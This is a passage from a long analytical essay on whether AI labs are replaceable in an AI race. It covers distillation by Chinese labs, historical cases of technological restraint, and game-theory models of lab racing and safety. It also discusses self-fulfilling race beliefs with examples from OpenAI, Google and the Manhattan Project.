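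This suggests that dependence on American models is real, though the sources are anonymous and the effect of the safeguards is hard to separate from that of the chip rule. Z.AI also adapted. It released another model that week, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large.

Copying goes in the other direction too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models, and *America First* credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs now use. Scaling01 found that the best Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips. This could be because of distillation, or because catching up is easier than leading. Distillation may also have limits. The Decoder's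 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest hacking tasks.

A lab that copies others can also overtake them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If the leaders stopped, a Chinese lab with enough chips might do the same. The illustration above assumes that the follower's own speed stays constant, but a lab that finds something new could speed up.

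### Technologies that people held back

People have sometimes declined to build technologies they could have built. Grace lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed or stopped. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide.

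Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case in which "someone else will build it" has proved wrong. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. Nearly thirty years later, there has been no credible report of one. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced one, but offered no proof. Technical difficulty explains only part of this, since scientists in Oregon cloned early human embryos for their stem cells in 2013, and a team in Shanghai announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys. Grace notes that countries barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even without an explicit agreement with one another. But hardly anybody wants a clone, and an investor would wait decades for any return.

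Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, was much more useful, and biologists held it back for only seven months. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Within a few years, companies were using the technique to make human insulin.

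Berg's group could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments, most of whom depended on public money. These scientists also had little to lose by waiting, because there was no industry yet. The episode is good evidence that competing scientists can pause together and then continue more safely, but it doesn't show that they would have given up the technology.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists thought this was reckless, and Chinese rules forbade it. A court later sent him to prison for three years. The editing tool he used was only about six years old, and it was cheap enough for a small team to use in secret. When a technology costs that little, a norm that nearly everyone respects can fail because of one person. His experiment put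 three children at risk, including one born later. A single violation with a sufficiently powerful AI could endanger everybody, so a rule against building one would have to hold better than the rule against editing embryos did.

AI is much more profitable than any of these technologies were when people held them back. Caixin Global puts AI investment at $581.7 billion, and the labs already have customers, shareholders and governments that want them to continue. The temptation to break a pause would therefore be stronger.

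The cost of training a frontier model makes restraint easier. Epoch puts the capital cost of the Horinger data center at $6.4 billion, and it is small by American standards, so a lone scientist could not train a frontier model in secret. Such data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch used satellite images of moving cooling-tower fans and, in one case, parked cars to work out when Horinger's buildings began operating. Satellites can't show what the chips are doing, though, and people can copy a finished model because it is only a set of files.

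### One lab, one country or everyone

If one of the three leading American labs left the field, the other two would probably match what it had built within weeks or a few months, so Premise 2 is close to true for a single lab. The delay would be longer if the lab had a large lead or if its rivals had been copying it. But Greenblatt's estimates roughly imply that even a two-month delay would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about one percentage point, which is a small part of the total risk but a very large effect for one company's decision.

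If all the American labs stopped, Chinese labs would be the most likely to take over. They might need about nine months to reach the current American level, according to scaling01's forecast, and longer if the new restrictions work. To go further, they would have about a seventh of America's computing power and no new American models to copy. They would probably still build what the American labs would have built, but more than a year later, and perhaps several years later. That estimate depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, which has not been measured, and on whether the idle American chips and the researchers stayed where they were.

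Some people would still think a Chinese lead of any length too dangerous. Scott Alexander replies in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, that nobody gained lasting power by being first with electricity or cars, and that a country two years behind in AI would normally just have slightly worse AI. A short lead would be decisive if recursive self-improvement gave the leader centuries of progress in days. But Alexander thinks nobody would then have time to check that the AI was still doing what they wanted, so the winner would be in as much danger as the loser.

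If every frontier lab stopped, in China as well as America, premise 2 would be false, as in the example of the five labs that all leave at once. Advanced AI would then come soon only if newcomers built it, and they would need billions of dollars, many chips and a site that satellites could see. Governments that wanted to stop them could probably do so for some years. Stopping them would get harder as chips and training methods improved, and nobody can take back the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

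## How rivals respond when one lab slows down

Rivals choose how fast to go, and when one lab slows down, it changes what the others stand to gain from speed. The estimates of delay so far mostly left this out and treated each rival's pace as fixed. Economists have built several models of how rivals choose their pace. Their results differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about what labs want, what labs know about one another and how quickly labs can react.

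### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both keep quiet than if both inform. People often describe AI labs as facing the same dilemma. In the table below, each cell gives lab A's result and then lab B's, and higher numbers are better.

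| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A is better off racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

The prisoner's dilemma fits the replaceability argument less well than it seems to. In that game, a lab races even when it is certain that its rival will stop, so it can't truthfully say that it races only because others do. A lab that would prefer to slow down if the others did is in an assurance game, where mutual restraint can last once everyone expects it. The payoffs in the table also represent each lab's own interests. The 1 is what a company gets when it loses its customers and its lead, whereas the replaceability argument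 concerns what happens to everyone else.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the AI race is one. The research organisation RAND modelled the race to AGI as a choice between accelerating and holding back, in which each side weighs the advantage of being first against the risks. According to Tan's summary, the dilemma disappears if the expected harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. In the table, this would reduce the 4 to less than 3, so neither lab would gain by breaking away from a shared slowdown. Whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma then depends on how dangerous each thinks racing is.

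### Why teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

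Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a level of care equal to µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. *n* is the number of teams, *e* is how much each team dislikes a rival winning, and µ is how widely skill varies compared with what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Adding teams lowers the level of care because a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. With many competitors, each team rarely wins, so cutting corners does it less expected harm but improves its chances by as much as before.

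Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how skilled the teams are raises the risk, because each team can then judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it cuts them. When every team's skill is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the runner-up is close behind.

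Somebody always builds the AI in this model, so premise 1 is true by assumption, but one team's departure still lowers the risk of disaster. If one of three teams leaves when all skills are public, the risk falls from 53% to 42%, because the remaining two are under less pressure. Halving the enmity between the teams while all three stay lowers the risk more, from 53% to 32%.

Extra teams can make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than caution, because the winner is then almost certain to be skilled enough not to need shortcuts. With µ at 5 and enmity at a half, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also qualifies the result about knowledge. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart in skill and more when they learn they are close. Making everyone's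 skill public is more dangerous than keeping it private only if a small lead is usually enough to win. The leading American labs are close together, so it is important to know how much a lead of a few weeks improves a lab's chance of winning.

In experiments, people behave somewhat like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. They often chose the unsafe option even when it carried the highest personal risk. Participants who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead, and pairs in which both had chosen it tended to continue. This suggests that a lab that slows down could make its rivals a little more careful, since they would no longer be behind, but would find it hard to keep to its decision as they pulled ahead.

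### What a month of delay costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how fast to go, rather than how careful to be, as teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Higher capability and rapid jumps in capability each add danger, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers.

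A lab's payoff is the product of three factors: the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, a discount for succeeding later, and the company's expected value. The first factor covers every lab because a catastrophe at any of them would wipe out the value of them all. The company's expected value is what it would be worth without the commercial prize, plus the prize multiplied by the lab's chance of winning it. A head start improves that chance but doesn't guarantee the prize. In the main example, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who tie has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish together.

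A lab deciding whether to take longer needs to know what Gan calls the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a month worth 1% would lower that hazard to 1.38.

Suppose one of three labs considers taking a month longer. The delay makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the industry's danger, so it brings a third of the benefit of a month's delay by all three. The lab loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because success comes later, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would be worth at least three times its 2.75% loss, or about 8.3% of its expected payoff.

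Gan's general formula for this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the example N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is a half. Under a common rule that makes every lab go at the same speed, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25% a month. Everybody's models become safer together and nobody's odds of the prize change, so the only cost of waiting is that success comes later. Competing labs demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

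| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

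Gan chose the common rule to maximize the labs' combined payoff and ignored effects on anyone else. In this example, even companies that cared only about their own value would agree to something close to a halt if the agreement bound them all. They race because of how the prize and the danger interact. If speed no longer affected the prize, the risk would fall almost as far as it does under the common rule. If each lab instead counted the whole danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed, competition for the prize explains about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule.

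Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, because each lab's research would advance all of them together and none could get ahead. Real labs publish late or keep some of their work private, so they still compete for a lead. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### When one lab slows down alone

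Gan next holds one of the three labs to a slower pace and lets the other two choose their best response:

| Capability research at the restrained lab | At each rival | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk with all three restrained | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If the lab slows to the level that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is a little over a quarter of what all three labs could achieve together, and the remaining risk is far too high for this to be a solution.

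The rivals' response adds to the benefit of the lab's restraint, whereas a strong version of premise 2 would predict that it cancels the benefit. If the rivals had carried on at 50%, Gan's formulas imply that the risk would be about 61%. Roughly 14 points of the 18-point drop in risk therefore come from the restrained lab's own models, and four come from its rivals' slower pace. To cancel the benefit, the rivals' models would have to become about one and a half times as dangerous as they were during the race.

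The lab would then finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to around 1%. Gan's formulas imply that its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe would be less likely, and that each rival's expected payoff would more than double.

These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a company that cares about its own value would not slow down alone. But a lab that says it cares about the outcome for everyone can't use these payoffs as an excuse, because in this example everyone else is much safer if it slows down.

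The result depends on an assumption that favours restraint, namely that each lab in the model has its own computing power and nothing moves to the others when it slows down. In reality, some of its chips and researchers would probably go to competitors, and part of the danger would shift to those competitors.

Whether rivals slow down also depends on the size of the prize. When one lab holds back slightly, each rival's chance of winning rises. This makes a further head start worth more to the rival, because its chance is closer to even, where a small advantage matters most. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize, divided by what each company is worth without it, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if that ratio is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With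 three labs the prize must be more than half of the industry's total value, with four more than two thirds, and with five more than three quarters. The main example is exactly at the threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one lab, but they do slow down in response to a large one.

Other economists have found that rivals follow a cautious lab. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts the industry towards speed, and above a critical number they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains, much as Tan does, that staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe (UChicago Harris, 2026). Yet if one firm can convincingly commit itself to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, whereas merely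 announcing good intentions gives them no reason to.

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of going first can cause firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may instead hold back to learn from a rival's experiment. A lab that slowed down for this reason would leave the risk of going first to its rivals, but waiting would not protect it if the first failure were a catastrophe for everyone.

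### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities and set the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore can't show whether labs race this hard, only how large the rewards for speed would have to be if they did.

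The results change considerably when the danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay in return for a 1.7% reduction in hazard, about seven times the reduction the common rule requires. The contest for the prize explains 44% of the gap on average, down from 65%. Gan gives no figure for lone restraint in this case, but the formulas imply that if one lab slowed to the common rule's level and its rivals did not change, the risk would fall to about 18.5%. That reduction would still be nearly a third of what the common rule achieves.

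The calibration fails if the risk is below about 12%, because the labs would then spend more than half their computing power on capabilities even without a contest. It also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and the forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months. In the model, each lab also has to choose one speed and keep to it, so none can react when it sees a rival pull ahead.

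The model does not include foreign rivals. The common rule lengthens takeoff by 51 months, far more than the American lead over China. If the rule bound only American labs, Chinese ones would have years to overtake them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, China's pace is partly a response to America's, and a model that included China would need to allow for that.

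Finally, the three labs in this model spend the same share on safety, and their AI systems are equally dangerous at any given speed. A lab that slows down therefore never hands the lead to a less careful one, so the results bear on premise 2 but don't test premise 3.

### Rivals who can watch and react

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race, pause, or keep pace with safety research, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what that research can handle. Beyond that point, the risk grows as the firm gets further ahead of the research.

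If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Both firms are safe until the rival, which is behind, reaches the dangerous level. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

One of their examples shows how much that expectation matters. A firm with a small lead has reached the limit of what safety research can handle. If its rival will join it at a safe pace after catching up, slowing down leads to lasting safety. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximizing firm keep racing.

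This seems to contradict Tan's model, in which a larger catastrophe deters nobody. The two models differ in how soon a rival can take over. In Tan's, the rival is ready to launch and just as likely to cause a disaster, so waiting does not reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, waiting provides safety until the rival catches up. The leading American labs, which are weeks or months apart, are closer to Tan's model, while the United States and China are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's.

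The models also seem to give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and being watched discourages them from cheating. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. At moderate levels of danger, a shared slowdown then survives only if rivals discover the cheating soon enough. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, similarly concluded from *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, that a slowdown among rival firms needs both trust and transparency.

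Tan expects monitoring to be most useful early in the race, while the leader is still well ahead. A leader that can see its rival is far behind can take more time on safety. Near the end, a firm that sees its rival about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### When every lab thinks itself the safest

Tan comes closest to modelling premise 3. In what the paper calls the saviour's trap, a lab believes that its own AI is likelier to be safe than its rival's. Its gain from launching first, compared with letting the rival do so, is

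pV − I + D(p − p′)

where V is the value of a safe AI, I is the cost of launching, D is the cost of a catastrophe, and p and p′ are the chances that the lab's own AI and its rival's would be safe. The last term is the saviour premium, the harm that the lab expects to prevent by getting there first.

Suppose launching costs 10, and a lab thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it gives its rival's AI the same chance, it will launch once a safe AI is worth 12.5. If it gives its rival's AI only a 70% chance and a catastrophe would cost 50, the saviour premium, which is the expected harm it avoids by launching first, is 5, and it will launch at 6.25. If a catastrophe would cost 100, it will launch even an AI worth nothing to keep its rival from going first. So the worse a lab thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to launch first, as long as it thinks its own AI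 is safer than its rival's.

A lab that reasons this way could be right, because going first lowers the risk if its rival really is more dangerous and about to launch. But if the rival believes the same about the lab, both will launch earlier. In Tan's model, the chance that an AI is safe depends on how long its developers have studied it. As an invented example, suppose this chance is 80% after 32 months of research, 70% after 24 and 63% after 20. If the labs' fear of each other brings the launch forward from 32 months to 20, the winner's AI will have a 63% chance of being safe, which is lower than either lab had feared its rival's would be.

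Overconfidence makes this worse. Among equally safe labs, the one that most overrates its own safety is willing to launch soonest, and so can win the race. Tan connects this with the unilateralist's curse, in which an action that any of several people could take tends to be taken by whoever most overestimates its value.

The same formula implies that a limited disaster could speed up the race. If an accident convinced all the labs that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, D would rise, and so would the saviour premium. Coxon, by contrast, thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements to slow down more feasible. The formula leaves out such agreements because it includes only two choices for a lab, to launch first or to let its rival do so.

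Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have reasoned like this, though Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush. In the model, leaders who believe their own lab is safer hurry whether or not they are right. Their opinions are therefore a poor guide to which lab, if any, is safer, and the model can't determine this either. An outside assessment that two rival labs both trusted could change their behaviour. If it found them about equally safe, the saviour premium would almost disappear, and fear of a catastrophe would no longer be a reason for either lab to launch first.

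## When belief in a race creates one

A lab that expects its rivals to rush may rush too, and the rivals may then do what it expected. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining such a prophecy as a belief that is false at first but causes people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is about to fail, and so many depositors rush to withdraw their savings that it does fail. This happens only in human affairs, since a forecast of when Halley's comet will return doesn't change its orbit.

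Merton also imagined two countries whose leaders think war between them is inevitable. Each country answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to bring about the war. The leaders can then mistakenly cite the war as proof that they were right. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved fail to see that their belief helped to create the facts that seem to confirm it.

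In AI, the belief would be that rivals will build as fast as they can no matter what this lab does. It is self-fulfilling if the rivals speed up only because they see this lab racing.

Other beliefs are true for each lab alone but false for all of them together. At a concert where everybody is standing, anyone who sits down alone will see nothing, but everyone could see if they all sat. In the earlier example of five equal labs, each lab is right that powerful AI would arrive almost as soon if it alone stopped, but this would not hold if all five stopped. Each lab is right because the other four would take up the work it left behind, not because anyone believes they would.

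A bank run can end once depositors trust one another to stay calm, because none of them wanted to withdraw. Trust isn't enough at a concert if each person would see a little better by standing while the others sat, so the audience would need a rule and somebody to enforce it.

### How much mistrust it takes

An assurance game shows how mistrust can produce a race that nobody wants. The table gives one lab's results, and its rival faces the same choice:

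| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the lab assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. A lab that puts p at 60% expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If its rival is equally doubtful, both race and get 2, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 4. Each then sees the other racing, and neither learns that the other would have held back if it had been slightly more confident that its rival would too.

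A lab's doubts about its rivals add up as the number of rivals grows. Suppose one racing rival is enough to cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and a lab thinks each rival has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others. With two rivals, the chance that both hold back is 81%, which is high enough for the lab to hold back too. With four rivals, the chance that all hold back is just under 66%, which is too low, so the lab races even though it expects each competitor to hold back.

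A lab needs less trust in its rival if it would lose less by holding back alone, for example because it could quickly detect a rival's sprint and catch up. If the table's payoff for holding back alone were 1 instead of 0, the required probability that the rival also holds back would fall from two thirds to a half.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3p, which is always more than 4p. The lab then races whatever it believes about its rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance won't change its choice. People who disagree about whether the AI race is self-fulfilling are therefore often disagreeing about the value of racing alone. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world will set it high, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of its AI will set it low.

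### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The release of ChatGPT fits Merton's definition quite well. OpenAI hurried partly because it expected Anthropic to release a chatbot, but Anthropic was keeping its model for research. Anthropic then released Claude less than four months after ChatGPT came out. By hurrying to beat a competing product, OpenAI helped bring that product to market. Anthropic might have released Claude in 2023 anyway, in which case OpenAI's hurry affected only the timing.

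The fear of Google that led to OpenAI's founding is a harder case, because much of it was justified. In 2015 DeepMind was trying to build AGI with Google's money. But Google was well ahead and had little reason to hurry. It published much of its research, including the transformer, and in 2021 it showed off a capable chatbot, LaMDA, without giving the public general access. In his 2015 email, Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. He did not describe a close race, so acting on that wish meant starting one.

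Fear of Google also helped fund OpenAI. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. A month later, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. The email became public years later in an antitrust case against Google.

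Google reacted quickly to ChatGPT. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The next month it described an internal presentation that laid out Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products that year, speed up its ethical reviews and "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

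That April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees had urged the company not to launch Bard, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. Google merged its two main AI labs the same month to speed up their work. According to the Washington Post, Google had also told researchers to hold back papers until it had turned their findings into products.

OpenAI's success therefore led Google to release products faster and less cautiously, and to become more secretive about its research. It is less clear that Google's research also sped up because, as Karnofsky noted, releasing a product earlier does not bring the underlying technology forward by the same amount.

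OpenAI began as a counterweight to one company, and within ten years people who left it had also started at least four competitors. Former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Musk openly cited distrust of the existing labs as a motive. These companies partly just moved researchers between employers, but they also attracted billions of dollars, some of which would probably not have gone to OpenAI.

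### What profit explains

Google had a commercial reason to hurry, whatever it believed about AGI. Its search business brought in about $162 billion in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly was an obvious threat to that business. The threat was real, so Google was not acting on a false belief when it responded. Once anyone had shown that the public would use such a product, several large companies would probably have built one.

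The computing power used for AI also began growing before the labs feared one another. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the amount used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded. At that rate, it increases about a millionfold in ten years. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that growth, because Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. Most of the rest came from companies deciding to spend more.

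AI companies decide how much to invest based on both expected profit and beliefs about their rivals. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He had a sound commercial reason, since Google could find other uses for spare data centres. But a company's loss from underinvesting depends on how much its rivals invest, and Google's rivals were deciding in the same way.

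Merton thought that history could sometimes show whether a belief had created the facts that seemed to support it. White trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. In industries where the unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared, so the exclusion had been causing the behaviour that supposedly justified it. In the equivalent test for AI, a leading lab would slow down where its rivals could see it, and outsiders would watch whether the rivals slowed down too.

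Without that test, the best guess is that several companies are building large models for profit, and are hurrying partly because they fear one another. A lab that says others would build AI anyway is therefore probably right, but its argument is weaker when it assumes that it played no part in making the others hurry.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began partly because its scientists wrongly believed they were in a race with Germany. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938, and many physicists believed Germany might have a two-year lead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In August 1939, Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany in 1933, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt.

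Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and Germany decided against one the following June. Belfield (2022) explains in *Are you really in a race?* that German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that other arms production needed the workers and materials. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports a similar explanation from the historian Mark Walker, who says the Germans expected to win before anyone could finish such a weapon.

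Historians disagree about when the Allies could have known this. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 an informant at a Norwegian plant had told Britain where its heavy water, a material for nuclear research, was going. The article says it went to only two addresses, at least one of them purely academic, and that Britain did not tell the Americans. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies had only fragments of intelligence and remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered. Having only two addresses suggests that the German project was small in 1942, but it could have grown, so the Allies still had reason to worry. They had much less reason by November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the mission to investigate German nuclear research, had by then concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable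 time, according to the same museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. In the museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from 1989, he recalls that James Chadwick, who led the team, told him in October 1944 about intelligence that the Germans were not working on one. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

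Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. According to *Rotblat Account*, the reason they most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. A reader of Belfield's essay argued that Rotblat had acted on information available to every scientist at Los Alamos. But Rotblat remembered that Chadwick heard such news before other people did, and that the intelligence chief forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues' decision to stay that winter is therefore weak evidence of their motives. But everybody knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and they still tested the bomb in July.

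By then the project had another purpose. Rotblat recalled that its director, General Leslie Groves, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from a weapon meant to deter Germany to one meant for first use against Japan. Because the change was gradual, there was no obvious moment when the scientists had to ask whether their original reason still held.

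The belief in a German bomb was mistaken, but it was not self-fulfilling, because the Manhattan Project was secret and so could not provoke Germany into racing. The real nuclear race came afterwards with the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949 with the help of secrets its spies had taken from Los Alamos. AI labs announce their best models publicly, so their rivals can react in a way that Germany could not.

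Belfield's other case is closer to Merton's definition. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, while America had about 40. The United States did not slow down. The Soviet Union soon began its own build-up, and by about 1970 it had more than a thousand. The American missiles were probably one of several causes of the Soviet build-up, along with the Soviet humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

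One reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and that letting Hitler have the only one would be so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the effort. Belfield largely agreed, and wrote that the scientists were arguably right to start. The essay also mentions that countries sometimes underestimate their enemies, as the United States did when it expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb. Another reader objected that such cases had not affected Belfield's conclusions. Belfield replied that the two main cases were meant as a warning and did not show whether overestimating or underestimating an enemy is more common. They do show that learning the truth about a rival may not stop a project that has thousands of employees and a new enemy. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos may have been right to start and wrong to continue,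 whereas Karnofsky's reasoning implied that the reverse could be true of a lab.

### Whether racing pays

People who think AI is a race usually point out that everybody is racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that what people are doing is a separate question from what would benefit them. Suppose a group of champions are playing chess as hard as they can, but all the prizes are for draughts. Any of them who wants a prize is making a mistake. In the same way, companies may be rushing to build AI although rushing is bad even for them.

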